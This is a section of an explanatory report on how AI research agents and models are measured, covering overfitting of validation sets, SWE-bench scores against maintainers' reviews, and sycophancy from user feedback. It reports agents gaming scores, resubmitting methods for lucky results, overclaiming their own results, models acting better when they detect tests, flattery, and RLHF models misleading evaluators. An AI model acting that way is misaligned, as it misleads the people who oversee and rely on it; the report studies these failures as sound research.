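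Choosing the final model by the 10% that guided the search gave only marginally different results from choosing it by the untouched 10%. The results should have been clearly worse if the agents had overfitted that first 10%, so Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to noisy scoring. When every attempt has its own validation split, a mediocre model can score best because its split is easy, and the sampling error no longer partly cancels when the agent compares two versions. Bugs in the scoring code could be worse, because they sometimes gave a model a perfect score, which no later model could beat.

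This explains most of the apparent conflict. Bertran and colleagues used their own software to score every model on the same examples, so the agents could neither change the test nor miscalculate the result. The choice of measure may also contribute. When many competitors have similar scores, a small loss of accuracy can move an agent down many places in a ranking.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap across a wider range of agents. Six agent designs, all using the model GPT-5.4, ran three times on each of 18 research tasks, with 100 attempts per run. The agents saw only validation scores, and the software then tested the best model once on separate data. The designs' average gains in the final test ranged from 0.13 to 0.19, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of a task's metric. The average difference between validation and test gains was 0.025 to 0.045, or 13%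 to 30% of the test gain, depending on the design.

Most of the improvement was therefore real, but these figures can't show how much the agents overfitted. Zou and colleagues report the absolute difference between validation and test results, so a run that did better in the test counts the same as one that did worse. They also record any test result below the starting point as no gain, which hides losses.

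### Checks that agents choose for themselves

In those experiments, the researchers decided how to score each attempt. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) left the checking to the agents. Each agent wrote a program to play a game and could test it as often as it liked. When the agent stopped, the researchers tried the program on game instances the agent had never seen. The simplest game was a dungeon-exploration game that the researchers had written. A number called a seed determines each instance of that game, so an agent could get fresh test data by choosing a new seed.

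In 65 of the 91 sessions that an agent ended by itself, the last check of the finished program included no new seeds. The scores that agents measured during development were not consistently too high or too low, but 18 of the 21 final claims that the researchers could compare with the hidden test were too high.

Fresh data also changed what the agents built. The researchers paused sessions partway through and continued each one in two copies, one with the old validation seeds and one with new seeds. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, nine of the twelve pairs finished, and in all nine the copy with new seeds produced the better program, by an average of 12.4 percentage points. The new seeds had no clear effect for Claude Opus 5, most of whose programs were already close to a perfect score at the pause, or for Claude Sonnet 5, which made little use of the validation seeds.

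Extensive research activity in an agent's records did not guarantee a good program. One agent spent about 190 hours on a program to play a version of the strategy game Civilization, investigated extensively, and played some 300 versions of the program. Its final version won none of 16 hidden games, while two other sessions with the same model and conditions produced programs that won 12 and 16.

Hiding the labels doesn't help if an agent can find the answers elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their system on 20 tasks from recent research, and it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code behind those 11 results and found that in five, the system had used public copies of the test data or chosen existing models whose earlier training gave them an unfair advantage. One of those five got a perfect score by looking up answers in a public copy of the test. The other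 six results were clean, and five of them were on tasks for which the system trained models from scratch.

A data centre without internet access would prevent the downloads, but the agent's underlying model may have memorised test answers during its original training. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that memorised answers would bypass both the short prompt and the one-bit replies. They recommend testing on data collected after the model's training ended.

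### Transfer to other tasks and models

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is to train a capable model using labels from a less capable one that makes mistakes. It stands in for people supervising AI systems that are more capable than they are. The measure is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

(s − w) / (c − w)

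Here w is the accuracy of the weak teacher, s is the accuracy of the strong model after training with the method, and c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, the teacher might be right 60% of the time, and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75% then recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 0.75 of the gap.

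Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which ran their own experiments and shared their findings. The two models under study were small, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and had to judge which of two chat responses was better. After five days, or 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 0.23.

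The comparison overstates the agents' advantage to an unknown degree. The agents could submit predictions for the test examples as often as they liked and see the score, so the test set effectively became a validation set, as Wen and colleagues point out. The agents also tried to game the score in ways that the researchers had not predicted. They exploited patterns in the data that had nothing to do with the weak teacher's labels, repeated near-identical runs and kept the one that scored best by chance, and used the scoring system to learn about hidden answers. The researchers disqualified the entries in which they detected gaming.

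Tests on new tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied two of the methods to mathematics and coding tasks, where the researchers could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the best human result for coding. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance in coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's own predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

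The researchers had less success when they tried one method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The two accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic describes it as the most effective one, while Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original task. Wen and colleagues report that the model's initial preferences between responses were too weak for the method to use in correcting labels, and suspect that they had not extracted those preferences well. This single trial doesn't show that the other methods would also have failed.

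### The August follow-up

Four months later, agents found methods that carried over much more consistently. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents typically tried about 150 methods per behaviour on small open models. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

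Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. This rewards improvement on all of them. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 53%, while one that closes 50% on all three scores 50%. The evaluation software also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on three tests of general ability.

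For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then used this hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further tests. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI system holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They also improved models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large as those used in the search.

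These experiments do test transfer, but only to fairly similar benchmarks, because the researchers chose each hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks in the search. When studying deception, for example, they distinguished lying under pressure from following an instruction to lie, and didn't expect a remedy for one to work for the other. Petri is itself a proxy, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

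The score covers several benchmarks, which makes it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting the peculiarities of one. This probably explains part of the difference from the April study's results. The agents in that study searched on a single chat task, and the researchers concluded that agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they are given. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of breadth directly by having agents optimise only one benchmark, and the result did not generalise.

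The two studies differ in other respects too, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Learning from a weaker model's labels | Reducing ten unwanted behaviours |
| Score that guided the search | One chat task | Three to five benchmarks together |
| What agents submitted | Predictions for test examples | Trained models |
| New tasks | Mathematics and coding | A hidden benchmark for the same behaviour |
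| New models | Claude Sonnet 4 | Open models up to 4.7 times as large |

An agent that submits predictions for individual examples has many more ways to extract information from the scoring system than one that submits a trained model. The agents in August still sometimes cheated. The researchers confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported as best came from these attempts.

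The August study also set an easier standard for success. A method counted as transferring if it improved on an untrained model, and the larger models had at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers did not take a method that agents had found on a small model and apply it to a production model, which was the step that failed in April.

A separate search used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Anthropic reports that the agent, a weaker model called Claude Sonnet 5, closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The agent searched directly on this large model and used Petri scores to guide the search. The result therefore shows that agents can optimise such a score on a production-scale model, but it doesn't test whether a method found elsewhere transfers to one.

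### What an isolated research system could detect

A research system in a closed data centre, with computing power and labelled data but no contact with users, could detect adaptive overfitting well. By the earlier formula, an audit set of 5,000 examples measures a model's accuracy to within 1.9 percentage points with 95% confidence if the system uses the set only once. The margin grows each time the system bases another decision on the same set, so the system has to ration its use, restrict each result to one bit or obtain new labels. ("The dispute over AI research confined to a data centre" discusses how far such a system could improve.)

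The agents that do the searching must also have no access to the audit set. In the experiments where validation scores stayed reliable, the researchers controlled access to the data with software rather than instructions. That software would also have to require a final check on fresh data, since the game-playing agents usually skipped this check even when they gave up almost nothing to get the data.

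The system could check for transfer among the tasks and models it has, but it would have to hold back whole tasks, not just examples, and the number of tasks would limit what it could conclude. Suppose it draws ten tasks at random from a large collection and a new method works on all ten. It can then be 95% confident that the method works on at least 74% of the collection, because a lower success rate would produce ten successes in a row less than 5% of the time. More examples of the same ten tasks would not raise the 74% figure.

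Model size is harder to sample. The system can test a method on small models of different sizes and see whether the gain shrinks as size increases, but it can confirm that the method works on its largest model only by training that model. It can do only a few such training runs, so it may have to commit to a method based on results from smaller models.

These checks don't cover tasks for which the system has no ground truth, since it can't include them in the draw. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures have no benchmarks yet, and that other failures may appear only in work that lasts for days. A shortcut that works on all of the system's data would also pass every check. In the April study, methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data still scored well on test data that the researchers had drawn from a different distribution.

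An isolated system that develops coding agents could therefore show that a new version passes more unit tests on projects it has never seen and in programming languages it did not train on, but could not show that maintainers would accept more of the new version's patches.

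## Test scores compared with expert review and measured work

METR asked open-source maintainers whether they would accept AI-written patches for problems in SWE-bench Verified, and found that they would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported problems from 12 open-source projects and uses unit tests to grade each patch. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one from pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 patches, written by OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, for 95 of the problems.

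The maintainers worked on private copies of their projects, restored to the state they were in when each problem arose. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. It asked them to apply their usual standards but to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers then either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although they rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

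The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. The adjusted score in METR's example could therefore be anywhere from about 42% to 62%, and METR's published error bars don't include this uncertainty. But the main result doesn't depend on the adjustment, since test scores were on average 24 points higher than acceptance rates with it and 35 points higher without it.

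METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have refused. If the tests often reject good patches, this makes the gap look too large. METR checked 31 failing patches across 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The check was small and METR hadn't chosen the patches at random, but correcting for the error rate it suggested barely changed the results.

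Reviewers rejected some patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's standards. In more serious cases, the patch passed the tests but broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without fixing the problem. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

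METR does not conclude that the agents were unable to write acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study also covers only one benchmark and one scaffold, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

### Did acceptance rise with the scores?

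Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Its standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the estimated rise was faster for acceptance rates than for test scores.

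METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person.

| Model | Horizon by unit tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
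| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests clearly give much longer horizons than the maintainers do. METR warns against reading a trend into the second column, because the benchmark's range of task lengths is too narrow to estimate such short horizons precisely.

Reed cites the study as a sign that scores can rise without merge rates rising. This fits the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, when many patches that would have failed the tests were replaced by ones that passed but had poor code quality, and acceptance hardly changed. The next step, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved code quality. Acceptance did rise over the whole period, so METR's figures support the claim that acceptance is far below test scores and, at most, that it rises more slowly. The grader was a fixed set of unit tests, not an AI, so the study does not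 measure what happens when a model's own verdicts set the score.

METR's *Notes*, a running list of its informal research, includes no repeat of the study with 2026 models as of mid-November. The closest later evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The apparent gains of the two oldest models named, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, respectively.

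The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many were not very original. This figure isn't comparable to the earlier acceptance rates, because someone would still need to write up such an idea properly. METR also estimated that human contributors spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% of extra speed. Agents were better value than people up to a budget that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model.

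### Tests that reject good work

The merge study examined patches that tests wrongly passed. Tests can also fail correct work, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found both faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

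An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher then made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34%). Neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts exclude any broken tasks among them.

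Some tests required details that were not in the instructions, so they failed programs that worked. Others checked too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete programs. In other cases, the instructions left out a requirement or were misleading about the correct behaviour.

Tests that reject correct work and tests that accept incorrect work partly cancel in the total score, but the remaining error changes as models change. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 70 have sound tests, 20 have tests that fail correct work, and 10 have tests that pass anything. An agent that can really solve half of each group scores 35 + 0 + 10 = 45. If it improves until it can solve 80%, it scores 56 + 0 + 10 = 66, so a real gain of 30 points appears as 21. Suppose it also learns to guess the unstated details that the 20 faulty tests require, perhaps because its training data included the original patches.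 It then passes the 16 of those tasks that it can solve and scores 82, although its code is no better.

OpenAI's figures suggest that models pass many broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. The audit doesn't establish how many of those passes come from weak tests, lucky guesses or memorised patches. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark.

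The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. A system that used agents like these to audit its own benchmark would find many of the faults but would tend to miss weak tests, which inflate its score.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A patch that passes its tests may still take a developer more time than it saves. In 2025, METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, with AI allowed on only some tasks. The developers felt that AI had made them faster, but the measured times showed that it had slowed them down. At the time, the best models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR later said that the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments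 makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

The developers knew the code well and had done the work themselves, yet they got even the direction of the change wrong. Their impression of their own speed was a proxy, and a poor one. ("Feedback from users of deployed systems" deals with ratings that users give to AI products.)

The result no longer describes current tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports a follow-up which found that newer models do speed developers up materially. But the trial's design had become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the raw data probably understated the gain.

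In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 5 of 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer keeps three of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, AI saves 2 of the remaining 14 hours, and the measured saving is 14% instead of 25%.

Many developers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once. Three overlapping tasks might each take two hours from start to finish, when each would have taken 1.5 hours alone. Timing each task separately would show a slowdown, even though the developer finished 4.5 hours of work in two hours.

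OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep leading coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers show that the researchers think the agents are very useful, but they don't measure how much more research gets done.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

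OpenAI also estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These estimates are evidence that the agents improved rapidly on work that was not designed as a test.

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing the software that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

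Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares such internal data with benchmark-based forecasts. At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the time horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Naam's benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Those estimates are extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises a model's general ability in one number. As a rule of thumb, the time horizon doubles with every five-point increase in the index. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 points, so a small error in the index could not explain it.

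A difference in how people measure task length could account for much more. METR's benchmark uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that a specialist who knows the work might be up to ten times as fast. A full tenfold difference would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold. The choice of an 80% success rate also matters. At OpenAI, success fell only from 46% to 35% when task length doubled, so a modest change in the required success rate changes the horizon greatly. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate how long agents can work reliably inside these companies, but not that they do so by a factor of 33.

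It is also hard to identify the cause of a gain in a company's internal measures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily determine the cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR said that much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

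*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track several quantities together, because no single one measures the extent of automation perfectly. These include how researchers spend their time, how many staff a company employs and how often AI errors escape human review. A company could then notice if it was merging more code but also finding more defects later, which it would miss if it tracked only the amount of code.

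### What became harder to measure

In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

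Horizons of this length are expensive to measure. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would mean paying for 3,200 hours of specialist work, so evaluators estimate many of the times instead. In the suite METR released in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times (METR, 2026). The upper limit of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. Within weeks, the leading models could do nearly everything in that suite, so METR had to build longer tasks again.

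METR's new suite also included work that calls for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task in which models designed evaluations for METR's own research and METR staff scored the designs. The staff did not consider any of them good enough to use, but they placed the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. A count of usable designs would have been zero both times and would not have shown this improvement. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few tasks of this kind, so METR can't say much about how quickly models are improving at them.

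Benchmarks may therefore measure progress best in the areas where AI is improving fastest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several capability measures after reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to verify, since developers can train models directly on problems that a program can check.

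Models' behaviour during a test is a newer source of error. METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the environment looks fake. It also reports that AI systems can, and do, behave better when they know they are being tested. If a new version recognises tests more often than the old one, its better score may reflect that recognition, and comparing the two versions no longer cancels the bias.

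### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no tasks or graders. Language models start with *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token in large amounts of text. If a model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p. *Perplexity* is e raised to the average loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

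A system could calculate its perplexity on unseen text without outside help, because the text itself provides the ground truth. Perplexity can also keep improving after models reach the maximum score on a pass-or-fail test. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics once the average loss fell to about 0.76.

But perplexity directly measures how well a model predicts text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the progress in that period came from training after pretraining, including training models to reason, so someone who followed only perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI's models had barely improved.

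Comparing models from different companies is also difficult because the models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1/8. One treats the word as a single token, so its loss is 2.08. The other splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, so its average loss per token is 0.69. The predictions are equally good, but the perplexities are 8 and 2. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokens and test text. Microsoft suggests that companies may need to report loss per byte of text rather than per token.

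Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stressed that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Kaplan wrote that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and that a complete system for pacing development would need to mitigate them.

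A limit on loss gives developers a reason to keep the measured loss high, when they would usually want it low. A developer could leave the kinds of text found in the test out of pretraining, which would make the model worse at predicting that text without reducing its other abilities much. The developer could also stop pretraining just short of the limit and use the remaining computing power for reinforcement learning, which would not affect the measured loss. In both cases, the model would become more capable while the official figure stayed within the limit.

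## Feedback from users of deployed systems

Perplexity, unit tests and maintainers' reviews all assess a model's work before anyone depends on it. After a release, users bring tasks that no test designer thought of. They know the context, such as how a particular colleague will take an email. They also keep using the result, so they may discover a fault long after a test would have ended.

Developers find these conditions hard to imitate. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its coding models in simulated projects. A real project also includes the person directing the model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this person is much harder to simulate than the computer.

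However, developers can't directly observe whether a user was well served, so they infer it from clicks, keystrokes and return visits.

| Signal | What the developer observes | What it infers | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | The answer was good or bad | Few people rate, and a pleasing answer may be wrong |
| Pairwise vote | Which of two answers a person preferred | One model is better than the other | The voter may not have checked either answer |
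| Accepted suggestion | A key press | The suggestion was useful | The user may delete it a moment later |
| Retention | The user came back | The product helps | The user may return from habit or because the first attempt failed |

Henley (2024), in *Evaluating your AI models in the wild*, describes a Microsoft feature that people used repeatedly soon after its release. When the team logged more detail, it found that users were accepting the AI's suggestions and immediately undoing them, so the repeated use was a sign of failure. Rejections can also be misrecorded. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an experiment with an open-source coding assistant in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the suggestion is good and the user is still reading it.

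### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

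OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence the company had before the release. Results from offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those for the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

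The contrary evidence came from OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said that this one "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' vague unease and released the model.

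The update also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI already used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

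0.3(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.3 − 0.7w

Training favours the honest answer until w, the weight on pleasing the user, reaches about 0.43. Two changes that each add 0.25 to w would pass if tested separately, but together they raise w to 0.5, and training then favours flattery.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because it measured thumbs ratings, among other things. These were the same kind of signal that had shaped the model, so the test could not serve as an audit set. Yet user feedback was also among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend when it recognised the problem, though OpenAI doesn't say which signals were decisive.

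OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems could block a release even if the A/B results were good. It promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. In the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's testing, OpenAI reported that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in preliminary measurements on real conversations.

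Not all users welcomed GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that people can form powerful bonds with AI models and that companies should give users months of notice before withdrawing one. A company that follows its users' wishes may therefore face pressure to keep behaviour it has decided is bad for them.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Experiments since the withdrawal suggest that many people rate agreeable models more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality than a less sycophantic model's, and trusted the sycophantic model more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) had 500 people talk to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI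 received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

People who recognise sycophancy are more divided about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 10% expressed positive feelings, some comparing the model's support to therapy, and about 9% expressed serious concern.

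Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared approval with accuracy. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with four prompts. One told it to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and the fourth gave only the task. In an automated test where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the model was 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% when given only the task, and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

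About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or used it to improve their emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, so a developer who selected for satisfaction would have discarded the accurate version. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, but a language model graded them, and short emails may leave little room for a difference.

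People rated the strongly sycophantic version no higher than the version without special instructions, which already agreed with users' stated opinions 71.7% of the time in another test. In this experiment, disagreement lowered ratings, but agreement beyond the default level did not raise them.

### Training on hearts

Meta has deliberately trained a model on such reactions. Users of its chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction, and they do so for about one answer in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on this reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

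| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data, answers containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model trained heavily on hearts learned to end conversations before the user had finished, sometimes saying goodbye in every message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

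The reward model predicted hearts accurately. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained on hearts, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate at which users gave hearts. Hearts were a less reliable proxy for usefulness. They correlated positively with helpfulness overall, but giving them more weight left less of the training effort for helpfulness, much as in the earlier example of tests and maintainability. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, trained on paid annotators' preferences, so the 16% fall is also a proxy measurement.

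Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't show that getting more hearts would keep more users, because people who already like a product may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return. In the live test, hearts rose from 0.1% to 0.128% of answers. If the link were causal and the retention figure also counts hearts per answer, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

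### Evaluators who became easier to mislead

A heart reaction shows only that someone was pleased. People whose job is to check whether an answer is correct might provide better information. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes these people's judgments less reliable. RLHF trains a model against a reward that imitates human ratings.

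The researchers trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, a general one based on votes from the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and one based on judgments of similar answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the problem's two simplest unit tests. This imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

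The evaluators had 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program, and earned more when they were right. Training changed their verdicts considerably but barely changed how often the models were correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers approved | Evaluators' overall error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
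| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
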